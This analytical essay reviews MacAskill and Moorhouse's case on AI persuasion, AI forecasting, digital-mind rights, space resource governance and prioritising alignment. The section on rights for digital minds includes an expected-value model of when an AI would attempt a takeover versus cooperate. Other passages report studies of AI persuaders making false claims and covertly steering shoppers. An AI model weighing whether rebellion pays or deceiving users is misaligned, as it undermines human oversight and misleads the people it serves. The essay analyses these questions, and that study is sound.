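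The benefit is also easy to exaggerate. In the more successful of the two 2026 experiments on believers, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, so the typical participant still thought the theory was probably true. About 23% of those who had leaned toward believing it ended up leaning against it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, have since studied theories about developing events. These are a harder test because an AI may have little reliable evidence to offer on, for example, the day of an assassination.

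### AI forecasters catch up

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that expert human forecasters still did better than the best language models. That comparison is out of date, although it isn't clear that AI has overtaken the experts.

The main comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, in which the Forecasting Research Institute scores AI systems against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017, or about a year of AI progress.

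The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' score. The best score came from the company Cassi AI. There could still be a real difference that is too small for the data to reveal. Also, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for the different questions that newer systems answer.

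Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, emphasizes this in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Another problem is that, for questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system could do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Their similar scores may therefore be mainly due to both staying near other people's good estimate.

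AI has done less well in other contests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum post that compares several analyses, lists four quarterly tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025 in which professional forecasters outscored bots, although one of the four differences was not statistically significant. On balance, the best AI systems are probably close to superforecasters on short yes-or-no questions.

AI forecasts would be useful even if people trusted them only on questions that can be checked. A town deciding whether to build a flood wall could get a good forecast for a few dollars, and residents could look up how often similar forecasts had been right. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that trust earned this way could extend to subjects that are harder to check. That is uncertain, because an AI that predicts inflation well may still give bad advice on whether a tax is fair, and no later event will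 show whether the advice was good.

### From one person's belief to a society's judgment

The persuasion experiments measure what one person believes after a conversation, but the fear is that a whole society will become worse at working out what is true and acting on it. The effect on society could be much smaller or larger than the effect on one person, for several reasons.

AI's effect on public opinion depends partly on how many people talk to it. If 5% of voters had one conversation with a campaign's AI, and their views shifted by the 1.9 points that remained after several months, average opinion among all voters would move by only about 0.1 points. But people may talk to AI every day. The effects of repeated conversations could add up, so that ten would shift a person's views by 19 points, or each conversation might only renew the same 1.9-point shift. Hackenburg and colleagues identify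 the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

Rival campaigns would also respond to each other. They might cancel out each other's effects on opinion but leave voters more cynical, and a study that measured only agreement would miss this. *Polarization by Design* (2025), a mathematical model of leaders with cheap persuasion technology, finds that competition could increase or reduce polarisation. A leader may want the public evenly divided because winning a majority is then cheap, but a rival could win it back just as cheaply. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) adds that real campaigns need people to accept AI persuasion and agree to engage with it, and that using it may lose people's trust.

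Society could reason worse even if every individual reasons better. Suppose 1,001 voters have to choose the better of two policies, and each has a 55% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose they all follow the same AI adviser, which is right 80% of the time. Each voter is much more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes. The loss would be smaller in practice, because real voters already copy one another and read the same news, so their mistakes aren't independent to begin with. But an experiment that tested voters one by one would detect only their improvement and miss the majority's loss of accuracy.

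Whether AI improves public reasoning also depends on what it replaces. An AI that is wrong 15% of the time would help if it replaced a partisan website that is wrong 40% of the time, but would do harm if it replaced a careful newspaper.

A better study would randomise whole towns instead of individuals. Some towns could get free access to an AI fact-checker or adviser for a year, others several competing ones, and the rest none. Researchers would measure how well residents predicted local events, whether they could tell reliable sources from unreliable ones without help, and whether their mistakes had become more alike. They could also check whether council decisions achieved what the council expected.

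Detecting a modest effect would take many towns, and people would still see AI content from elsewhere. Researchers also couldn't ethically flood a town with lies for a year. They could learn something about the harms by comparing places that real AI campaigns reached at different times, but this would be less reliable because the people running the campaigns choose their targets.

### Which AI to trust

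Honest AI might not solve the problem if people can't distinguish it from dishonest AI. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether participants felt the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people thought an AI promoting a conspiracy theory was about as unbiased as one arguing against it.

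*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) gives a similar example from selling. In its two experiments with 2,012 people, some participants shopped with a chatbot that tried to steer them toward sponsored products. Only 22.3% of those participants noticed any bias.

Dishonest assistants would also make the honest ones less useful. Suppose a share $h$ of assistants always support the truth, while the rest support whatever their owners want, which is true half the time. If a person starts with no idea whether a claim is true and can't tell the assistants apart, then after one supports the claim, its probability of being true is

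$$\frac{1+h}{2}.$$

If 90% of assistants are honest, the claim is 95% likely to be true. If only 20% are, it is 60% likely, and the person learns little even when her own assistant is honest. The stubbornness that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear could therefore be a reasonable response when many assistants are unreliable.

Users may not choose honest AIs either. People who talked to the AI promoting a conspiracy theory rated it as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, than people who talked to the AI arguing against one. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users also gave better ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. So the assumption that competition will favour honesty looks too optimistic where people can't check the answers. It is more plausible where mistakes soon become obvious, as when an AI gives a programmer code that doesn't run.

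People who know the least about a subject have the most to gain from good advice but may also be the easiest to mislead. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), a chatbot corrected people's mistaken beliefs about money. Those with below-average financial knowledge changed their beliefs more and generally found the chatbot more credible. The chatbot was right, so this helped them, but they might have put just as much trust in one that was selling bad investments.

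### Tools for reasoning together

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build and test AI tools for collective reasoning now, so that the tools are widely used by the time an intelligence explosion is under way. For fact-checking, their model is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write notes that add context to misleading posts and other users vote on the notes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this works better than earlier fact-checking partly because readers see the context beside the claim. AI could write such notes faster and point out manipulative arguments as well as false claims, and having people vote on its notes could help readers trust it.

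They also propose using AI negotiators when agreements fail because neither side will reveal its secrets. Two companies could each tell an AI delegate the worst price they would accept, and the delegates could report only the final deal and then delete everything else. This would help only if both companies could verify the deletion.

Fact-checking has the longest record of trials, and the results are mixed. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews some of these trials. Fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom made beliefs more accurate, and the improvement was still detectable two weeks later. Fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada lost their effect within weeks. An hour of in-person training in India did not measurably improve people's ability to spot misinformation.

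The paper then tests a fact-checking chatbot in three countries and measures how well people do without it a week later. As its title indicates, using such a chatbot doesn't always teach people to judge for themselves. That matters less if they always have a good checker at hand, just as people who rely on calculators can still do their accounts. But they would then depend on whoever runs the checker.

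Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could influence debates by deciding which positions their models would argue for. The owner of a fact-checker that everybody trusted would have similar power. Having several independent checkers would limit that power and make it less likely that everyone believed the same mistake. Outsiders could test each checker on claims they already knew to be true or false, including some that would embarrass its owner, and publish the results.

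## Whether early rules for digital minds and space would last

MacAskill and Moorhouse think early decisions about digital minds and space may be much harder to reverse than a decision to rely on a fact-checker that turns out to be dishonest, because rules that governments make soon could still be in force during an intelligence explosion and long after it. Nobody has yet shown that a digital mind exists, and nobody mines asteroids, so it would make sense to leave both subjects to later generations if they could easily change the early rules.

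### Minds that nobody can test for

Scientists have no agreed criteria for consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect companies to build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether any of them feel anything. They also say consciousness may be a confused idea. Biologists worked out how living things function without finding a single essence of life, and researchers could similarly explain the mind without finding a single essence of consciousness.

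Even a reliable test would leave hard ethical questions. A company could shut down an AI system, restart it a year later with its memories intact, or run a thousand copies that gradually diverge. Deleting one of those copies might be like killing a person, or more like making someone forget an afternoon. It is also unclear whether the thousand copies would count a thousand times as much as one. Developers also choose what their systems want, so someone has to decide which desires are acceptable to give them.

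Asking AI systems whether they have feelings won't settle much, because companies have commercial reasons to train them to give either answer. Many customers want a companion that seems to care about them, or a convincing imitation of a dead relative, and those products sell better if they appear to have feelings. But an AI that asked for wages or objected to deletion would be a nuisance to its owner, so developers also have a reason to train systems to deny having feelings, or to say that they like to serve. If a company trained all its customer-service models to deny having feelings, their denials would be no evidence, because the models would give the same answer whether or not they had feelings.

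MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible treatment of digital minds to factory farming. Meat chickens now grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s, and hens often lay up to 300 eggs a year, while their wild ancestors laid 10 to 15. Breeders selected for output without regard for the chickens' welfare, and owners who select AI systems for productivity could be just as indifferent to how the systems fare. The comparison is limited because chickens inherited the ability to suffer from ancestors that needed it to survive, and nobody knows whether anything in AI training would produce a similar ability.

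### Forecasts from 67 experts

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, asking for probabilities and reasons. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Participants were told to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly things can go for them.

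The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will eventually create one. The median chance of this happening by a given year was:

| By | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Caviola and Saad then asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine learning system that arrives by 2040. The median estimate was that digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. This is probably the best reason in the survey for thinking about rules early, because a law written with a few laboratory systems in mind might cover the equivalent of a billion people before the legislature reviewed it.

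Participants disagreed about whether those lives would be good or bad overall, leaning slightly toward good. They thought the public would underestimate how much welfare digital minds were capable of. Within ten years of the first digital mind, they expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm, but only limited support for full civil rights. They also expected only a minority of AI systems without experiences to claim to have them, and only a minority of digital minds to deny having them. Even so, a 5% error rate among a billion systems would mean 50 million giving false reports about whether they have experiences.

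The survey's main weakness is its sample. Caviola and Saad found participants partly through groups that study digital minds, and warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think the subject is important. They cite a larger survey in which AI researchers and members of the American public both gave 2050 as the year by which AI has a 50% chance of having subjective experience. The median in their own survey was also 2050, which suggests the sample didn't distort the timing much. But the public has no special evidence about AI consciousness, so its agreement with the researchers does little to show that either group is right.

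Nearly nine in ten participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. That might be a reason to wait, since very capable AI could then help to work out which systems are conscious. It could certainly help with the neuroscience, but its judgement about whether AI systems like itself have feelings would be unreliable if its developer had trained it to give a convenient answer. This question is harder to delegate to AI than drug discovery, where researchers can check the results by seeing whether patients recover.

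### Welfare measures and personhood laws

In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for the arrival of digital minds, and of only one leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged the possibility. Anthropic had started a research programme on the welfare of its models and had published welfare assessments in the document that accompanied a new model. These measures are voluntary and so far have mostly consisted of research. A company that found evidence of suffering in its best-selling model would face a much more expensive decision, possibly while competing with a company that had not looked for such evidence.

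Several American states have passed laws in the other direction. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum essay, counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that declare AI non-conscious, deny it legal personhood or include related rules. It lists four as passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's bill excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". According to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), the state's Senate passed it 26 to 6 and its House 93 to 2. Oklahoma's House passed its own bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

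Other bills go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. Fox News describes a Missouri bill that would do the same and also keep AI from marrying, holding corporate roles or owning property.

The sponsors have understandable reasons. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*, Representative Cody Maynard of Oklahoma said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" and mentioned people who try to marry their AI companions. Other common motives are religious belief, child safety and keeping humans accountable for the harm their machines do. The last of these is the strongest, because if an AI agent could be a legal person, a company might let an agent with no money sign its riskiest contracts and leave the victims to sue the agent.

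But that argument supports only denying AI personhood. Animals aren't legal persons, yet cruelty laws protect them because legislators accept that they can suffer. A legislature that declares AI incapable of feeling has answered a scientific question by vote, and an official who later found good evidence of suffering would face a statute that rules it out. The forum essay similarly calls declarations of non-consciousness especially unwise, and treats personhood as a harder question on which lawmakers should avoid a lasting decision for now.

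### Rights and votes for minds that can copy themselves

MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for giving digital minds some legal rights, mostly ones that require others to leave them alone. These could include rights to own property, make contracts, sue people who harm them, be switched off if they choose, and not be tortured. The right not to be tortured might protect humans too. A blackmailer with advanced enough technology could threaten to torture a simulation of someone's child, and the threat would work even if the parent was only half convinced that the simulation could feel.

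Some rights would have no human equivalent. Anyone with a saved copy of a digital mind could restart it after it had asked to stop, so MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected. They also propose minimum standards for the minds developers may create. A sentient system should be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse a task for good reasons, and say it wants to leave. Accuracy is difficult to ensure because a developer can train a system to sound content.

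They think such regulation shouldn't depend on agreement about which systems are conscious, since people probably won't agree. A law could instead apply to any system with, say, lasting memories and stable preferences. It would then cover some systems that feel nothing. That would do little harm if the law only forbade torture, but a lot if it granted property and political power.

Voting shows the problem most clearly. If digital minds have moral standing, it seems unfair to deny them political representation, but "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. If a country with 100 million human voters gave the vote to a million AI instances, and the instances doubled every month, they would outnumber the human voters after seven months. Whoever could afford the computing power could buy an election, and a developer could choose the AI voters'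 opinions as well as their number.

Giving one vote to each model instead of each copy would encourage companies to release thousands of slightly different models. Reserving a fixed share of seats for all digital minds would stop copying from diluting human votes, but somebody would have to choose the share, and the fastest copiers would still dominate the voting for those seats. Copying doesn't weaken a right not to be tortured, because the right means the same thing however many minds hold it.

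The main objection to giving AIs rights is that it could make an AI takeover easier. An AI that could own property and make contracts could buy data centres and hire people, so if it had goals of its own, it would start from a stronger position. It might also gain influence gradually, without planning to. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and say they don't want AIs to have as many rights as possible.

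Rights could also give an AI less reason to seize power, but whether they make people safer depends on how much power comes with them. Suppose an AI values complete control at 100, and an attempt to take over would succeed 10% of the time and otherwise leave it with nothing. The attempt is worth 10 to the AI, so legal freedoms that it values at 15 would be enough to make it cooperate. But if those freedoms raised its chance of success to 20%, the attempt would be worth 20, and it would do better to rebel. A right to refuse tasks gives the AI something it may value but little it could use against people, while unlimited property also gives it resources it could use against them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work for now is research into which rights would be desirable, and under what conditions.

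### From a temporary lead to a permanent one

The concern about space is also that whoever moves fastest will keep what they get. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which was a modest regional power in the mid-1500s and had increased its territory fifty-fold by 1900, partly because of better military technology. The technological advantage didn't last, but most of the land is still Russian. Other empires that expanded in the same centuries lost nearly everything they took, so seizing land early doesn't guarantee keeping it. One difference is that much of the land those empires took had large populations who fought for independence, while the asteroids have no inhabitants.

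A head start in space can become a permanently larger share of resources. If two countries' space industries both double in size every year and one starts three years earlier, the leader's industry is always eight times as large. If each country claims resources in proportion to the size of its industry, the leader will have about 89% of them when they have all been claimed, and will keep that share even after the other country catches up in technology. If they had agreed beforehand to take half each, the leader would only have got its half sooner.

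Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually grow far larger than all industry on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the share at around two billionths, but the smaller figure strengthens their point. A country that took most of the resources in space might come to dominate other countries without attacking them or making anybody poorer in absolute terms. It would also have a strategic advantage, because its factories would already be in space while rivals would have to lift everything out of Earth's gravity.

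### Ten billion galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that people could possibly reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. They add that launching 10 billion probes of 1 kg each, one for every galaxy, at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The arithmetic is right. The energy of a probe with mass $m$ is

$$E=(\gamma-1)mc^2,\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.99^2}}\approx 7.1,$$

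or about $5.5\times10^{17}$ joules per kilogram. Ten billion probes need $5.5\times10^{27}$ joules, and the Sun emits that much in about 14 seconds.

The 14-second figure is a minimum, as they say, and it assumes that someone can collect the Sun's entire output and turn all of it into motion. It also leaves out braking, without which a probe arriving at 99% of the speed of light would fly straight through the galaxy. To brake with a perfect rocket that emits only light, a probe needs about 14 kg at launch for each kilogram that arrives, which raises the 14 seconds to a little over three minutes. With exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, still far beyond any present engine, it needs about 300 billion kilograms for each kilogram that arrives. A sail that drags against the thin gas between the stars might slow the probe without fuel, but nobody has tried one on anything like this scale.

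The 1 kg assumption is also uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that 2 grams of storage as dense as DNA could hold maps of a million people's brain connections, most of the text on the open web and the genomes of 10,000 species. They point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and contains the machinery to start a forest. But an acorn needs soil, water and air, while a probe would need to build its first factory out of rock and ice, which is much harder than storing the information.

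Even at this speed, the probes would take around a decade to reach the ten nearest star systems and 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to reach most of the galaxies. Slower probes could reach fewer galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries the distant ones away.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that first movers in space would have an advantage, since the speed of light limits how fast anyone can chase them. Their argument works well for nearby stars. If one country launches at 99% of the speed of light and a rival launches a year later at 99.9%, the rival overtakes after about 110 light-years, by which time the first country has passed thousands of stars. But over the distances to other galaxies, a slightly faster probe matters more than a long head start, unless the leader can stop its rivals from launching at all. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years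 away, so a rival travelling at 99.04% of the speed of light would get there before a probe that left a thousand years earlier at 99%.

They also suspect that settled star systems would be easy to defend. Attackers would have to cross huge distances for little gain, and a cloud of dust around the system could destroy anything arriving at close to light speed. An attacker could slow down before reaching the dust, but that would give the defender more time to see it coming. They know of no standard analysis of this question, so their conclusion that the first division of the stars would last indefinitely is a guess. The Solar System matters more for rules made soon, because whoever controls it controls who can launch from it.

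### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over any part of outer space by use, occupation or any other means. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

The Outer Space Treaty doesn't settle who owns material that a miner removes. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let companies own what they extract. Supporters compare space to the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns the fish it catches. Russia has criticised these laws. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session* records that Mexico has insisted on shared benefit as well as non-appropriation.

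The fishing comparison weakens as mining grows. A company that dug up an entire asteroid would own all of it in practice, though its government had never claimed any. A company could also cover the best sites on the Moon with equipment and ask everyone else to keep a safe distance, and so control the land without claiming it. A government that found even these limits inconvenient could leave the treaty on one year's notice.

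### The agreements expected by 2027

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that countries were likely to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and that people were discussing a new treaty. They gave this as one of their main reasons for urgency. In a footnote, they say the treaty claim is based mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants.

The one public document they cite, *UNISPACE IV* (2024), is much more modest. In it, the UN's space office, UNOOSA, proposes a conference in 2027, the 60th anniversary of the Outer Space Treaty. The office suggests that countries could consider drafting a declaration and hopes that more of them will join the existing treaties, but it doesn't mention a new treaty.

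Even agreeing to hold the conference has been difficult. The decision belongs to the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which makes every decision by consensus. COPUOS's *UNISPACE IV* (2025), a draft text, records that members wanted more information about funding before they agreed to the conference. By June 2026, Italy had put forward a proposal with 30 co-sponsors, and China said it supported holding the conference, but the committee still couldn't agree. It postponed the decision to a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026). The result would then go to the General Assembly.

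Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, describes the UN's space committee struggling with ordinary business. The committee has grown to 110 member states, and the UN cut its June session by a day because it was short of cash. Delegates argued over the phrase "developing countries", which the United States had rejected and China wanted to keep. They failed to adopt their own report, so they left without an agreed agenda for 2027.

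The talks on space resources have done better. A working group that COPUOS set up in 2022 has a five-year mandate that includes developing possible new "international governance instruments", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024). In April 2026, its chair said the group was aiming for consensus by 2027 on a first set of recommended principles and planned up to six more meetings before the next year's session, the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* reported. Members appear to agree broadly on the concepts the principles should cover, though they have submitted additional text, according to COPUOS's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*.

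These principles would not be a treaty. A draft preamble from COPUOS includes a statement that they create no legally binding rights or obligations, though the wording is still in brackets because members haven't settled it. The most likely result in 2027 is therefore a set of recommendations, and members might not agree even on those. The forecast of major new agreements looks too optimistic. This makes the work somewhat less urgent, since no binding rule on asteroids is about to become fixed, but there may also be no treaty text to which anyone could add a clause about other star systems.

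Activity in orbit might force some decisions sooner. The programme in UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) lists an event Spain held during the June 2026 session on protecting dark skies for astronomy, which covered orbital data centres and the sale of reflected sunlight. If AI companies move computing into orbit to get more sunlight, they will want secure access to good orbits long before anybody needs a licence for an asteroid. National regulators would probably decide most of the early cases, and they could set precedents without any UN agreement. But one side event on astronomy is weak evidence that this will happen soon.

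### A rule that lasted and a rule that didn't

The Outer Space Treaty is evidence that an early rule can outlast the people who wrote it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the treaty, the last significant international agreement on space, has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Countries signed it before anyone had walked on the Moon, and no country has claimed any part of the Moon since.

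But countries have given up very little by obeying the Outer Space Treaty's ban on claiming territory. At first nobody could have made money from the Moon, so claiming part of it would have caused a diplomatic quarrel and earned nothing. When mining began to look possible, four countries kept the ban but passed laws that narrowed its meaning in their companies' favour.

The rules for mining the deep seabed did worse. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals there were the common heritage of mankind, and an international authority would license mining, limit production and make companies share their technology. The United States and several other rich countries refused to join on those terms. In 1994, before commercial mining had begun, governments removed the production limits and the requirement to share technology, and reserved a seat on the authority's council for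 the world's largest economy. The United States still didn't join, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for seabed mining in international waters.

The countries best able to mine the seabed had never accepted the original rules for it. Both superpowers, however, accepted the space treaty, and each had reason to fear that the other would claim the Moon first. A rule seems to last when the countries strong enough to break it would rather keep it. An intelligence explosion could change that preference very quickly by making asteroids valuable while leaving one country far ahead of the others.

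This is a problem for the proposed limit on missions beyond the Solar System. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a new treaty could include the limit without much objection because nobody is paying attention to the subject. They are probably right that it would be easy to agree, but as with the ban on claiming the Moon, it would be easy because no country would have to give anything up yet. Countries' signatures would therefore be weak evidence of what they would do later.

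They also suggest rules that take effect only after a set event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would match Earth's in about six and a half years. If it doubled every three months, it would take about 20 months. Governments would have to respond within that time, while the leader still depended on them for launch sites, parts or customers.

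MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if a grab for resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. This seems the best argument for setting rules now. A written limit won't restrain a country that no longer depends on others, but it could give the rest an agreed point at which to object before then. Non-binding recommendations could serve this purpose if they were precise, for example if they stated how much of an asteroid or how many lunar sites one operator may take.

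Rules on digital minds would persist for different reasons. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by majority vote, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates the legal obstacle when it argues that every state law denying AI personhood closes the question permanently. The political obstacle to repeal could be much larger. By the time good evidence of AI suffering appeared, companies might own systems with as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. Protecting those systems would be very expensive for their owners, a state that acted alone could lose business to its neighbours, and the systems would have no vote. Public belief that the systems suffer might not be enough to protect them, since most people believe that chickens can suffer and farms still slaughter more than 70 billion of them a year.

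Broad rights could be even harder to reverse than a ban on them. If legislators gave AI systems the right to own property and vote, and later learned that the systems felt nothing, they would have to take those rights away from voters who could organise, hire lawyers and make copies of themselves. A law against torturing AI systems would be easy to repeal, because it gives the systems no power to resist repeal. So it makes sense to begin with protections against severe harm and to hold back political rights. Some mistakes would still be irreversible, since a later law couldn't help minds that had already suffered and been deleted.

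Legislators could also make their laws easier to correct. A state can make companies liable for what their AI does without including any finding about whether AI can feel, and it can have the law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it.

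## How to divide effort between alignment and other problems

A lawyer who spends the next two years on rules for digital minds or asteroids can't spend them on preventing an AI takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse think single-issue voters on AI are probably making a mistake. They also say it would be surprising if people should focus only on a few familiar risks, such as AI takeover and bioweapons. This second claim is fairly modest, since someone could agree with it and still want 90% of all effort to go into alignment.

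In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts work on improving the futures in which humanity survives "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival, and isn't confident that either should come first.

### How much the risk estimate matters

In his exchange with Colbourn, Moorhouse compared two people who put the risk of AI takeover at 60% and 1%. He assumed that work on takeover and work on everything else were equally tractable and neglected. A project that removed a tenth of the takeover risk would lower it by six percentage points on the first person's estimate and a tenth of a point on the second's, so the first should value it 60 times as much. Work on the other problems helps only if people avoid a takeover, which has a 40% chance on the first view and a 99% chance on the second, so the first person should value that work about 0.4 times (40/99) as much as the second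 does.

So two people who put the chance of a takeover at 1% and 60% differ sixtyfold on that risk but only 2.5-fold on the value of preventing coups or protecting digital minds. Someone who accepted Christiano's 50% as an overall estimate would value this other work about half as much as the person at 1%, and someone who accepted Colbourn's 90% would value it about a tenth as much. Its value becomes negligible only for someone who is nearly certain of a takeover.

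But Colbourn has a good reply, because the halt he wants would also remove most of the other problems. If 30 of the first person's 40 percentage points come from futures in which governments halt development, much of the other work helps only in the remaining 10, and its relative value drops from 0.4 to about 0.1.

Moorhouse's calculation also compares two people's opinions of the same work, so neither can use it to choose which work to do. To choose, they need to know how much value the other problems would destroy in a world that had avoided takeover.

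### The Better Futures model

MacAskill's model includes this missing quantity. It puts the expected value of the future at roughly $S \times F$, where $S$ is the chance that humanity survives this century and $F$ is the expected value of the future if it survives, as a share of the best feasible future. Surviving here means avoiding any catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless, whether through extinction or misaligned AI.

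MacAskill gives an example with an 80% chance of survival and an $F$ of 10%, which he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. On these numbers, raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

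In general, the ratio of the two gains is

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}.$$

The ratio is above 1 whenever $S$ is greater than $F$, and survival is the bigger problem when the ratio is below 1. In a comment under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill says that with $F$ at 10% or less, his argument about scale holds as long as catastrophic risk is below 90%, though it gets much weaker as the risk rises. The table gives the ratio for other inputs.

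| Chance of survival | $F$ = 10% | $F$ = 50% | $F$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 6 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 36 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 891 | 99 | 11 |

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) puts the ratio between 1.9 and 9,801 and leans toward the higher end. The ratio also depends on which improvements are counted as equal. The figure of 36 compares removing the same proportion of the shortfall in $F$ and in $S$. If each rises by one percentage point instead, the gain from $F$ is only eight times the gain from $S$.

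The value of $F$ is the hardest input to defend. Forethought defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of what a person thinks could happen, so an $F$ of 10% means that the average surviving future is a tenth as good as that. MacAskill imagines a common-sense utopia, a rich society like ours without its most glaring flaws, and suggests that it might be far closer in value to the present world than to the best futures. Someone who thinks that a safe, free and prosperous Earth would achieve most of what matters might put $F$ at 90%, and for that person survival comes first even if the chance of survival is already 80%. This is partly a moral disagreement about how much value lies beyond such a world, so better forecasts of AI won't settle it.

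The model also treats $S$ and $F$ as independent. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an $F$ of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an $F$ of 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, so the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9%. This makes reducing the risk about a fifth as valuable as it first seemed, and working through both cases raises the ratio from 36 to about 185. Forethought accepts that the correlation could instead be negative. If AI software can become extremely efficient, takeover may be more likely, but a future that avoids it could also achieve more.

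None of these ratios compares alignment with everything else. Survival also depends on problems other than alignment, such as preventing an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone. MacAskill gives teaching AI good values as an example of improving the futures in which people survive, so some alignment researchers are already working on $F$.

### Why scale doesn't set the budget

The gains of 0.72 and 0.02 assume that each problem is solved completely, but an extra grant will make only a little progress on either. On MacAskill's numbers, a grant that removed 1% of the risk to survival would add 0.02% of the value of the best future. If the same money could remove only 0.02% of the shortfall in $F$, it would add about 0.014%. The funder should then choose survival, even though eliminating the whole shortfall would add 36 times as much value as eliminating the whole risk.

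How much a grant achieves depends partly on how many people already work on the problem, because the first people to work on it usually do the most promising work. Forethought expects work on flourishing to be 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival, measured by money and labour adjusted for quality. It calls this a rough guess and did not base it on a count of budgets or staff. A count would depend heavily on how each problem is defined. For example, many people work on the risk of autocracy, but very few work on preventing AI-enabled military coups. Counting everybody who defends democracy would make work on concentrated power look well funded.

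Forethought also guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. But it puts the difference in scale at about 100. Multiplying its figures together makes work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival, yet Forethought concludes only that the two are at least comparable in value. This caution seems wise, because MacAskill names tractability as the strongest objection to his view, and a hundredfold error in the tractability guess could remove the whole advantage.

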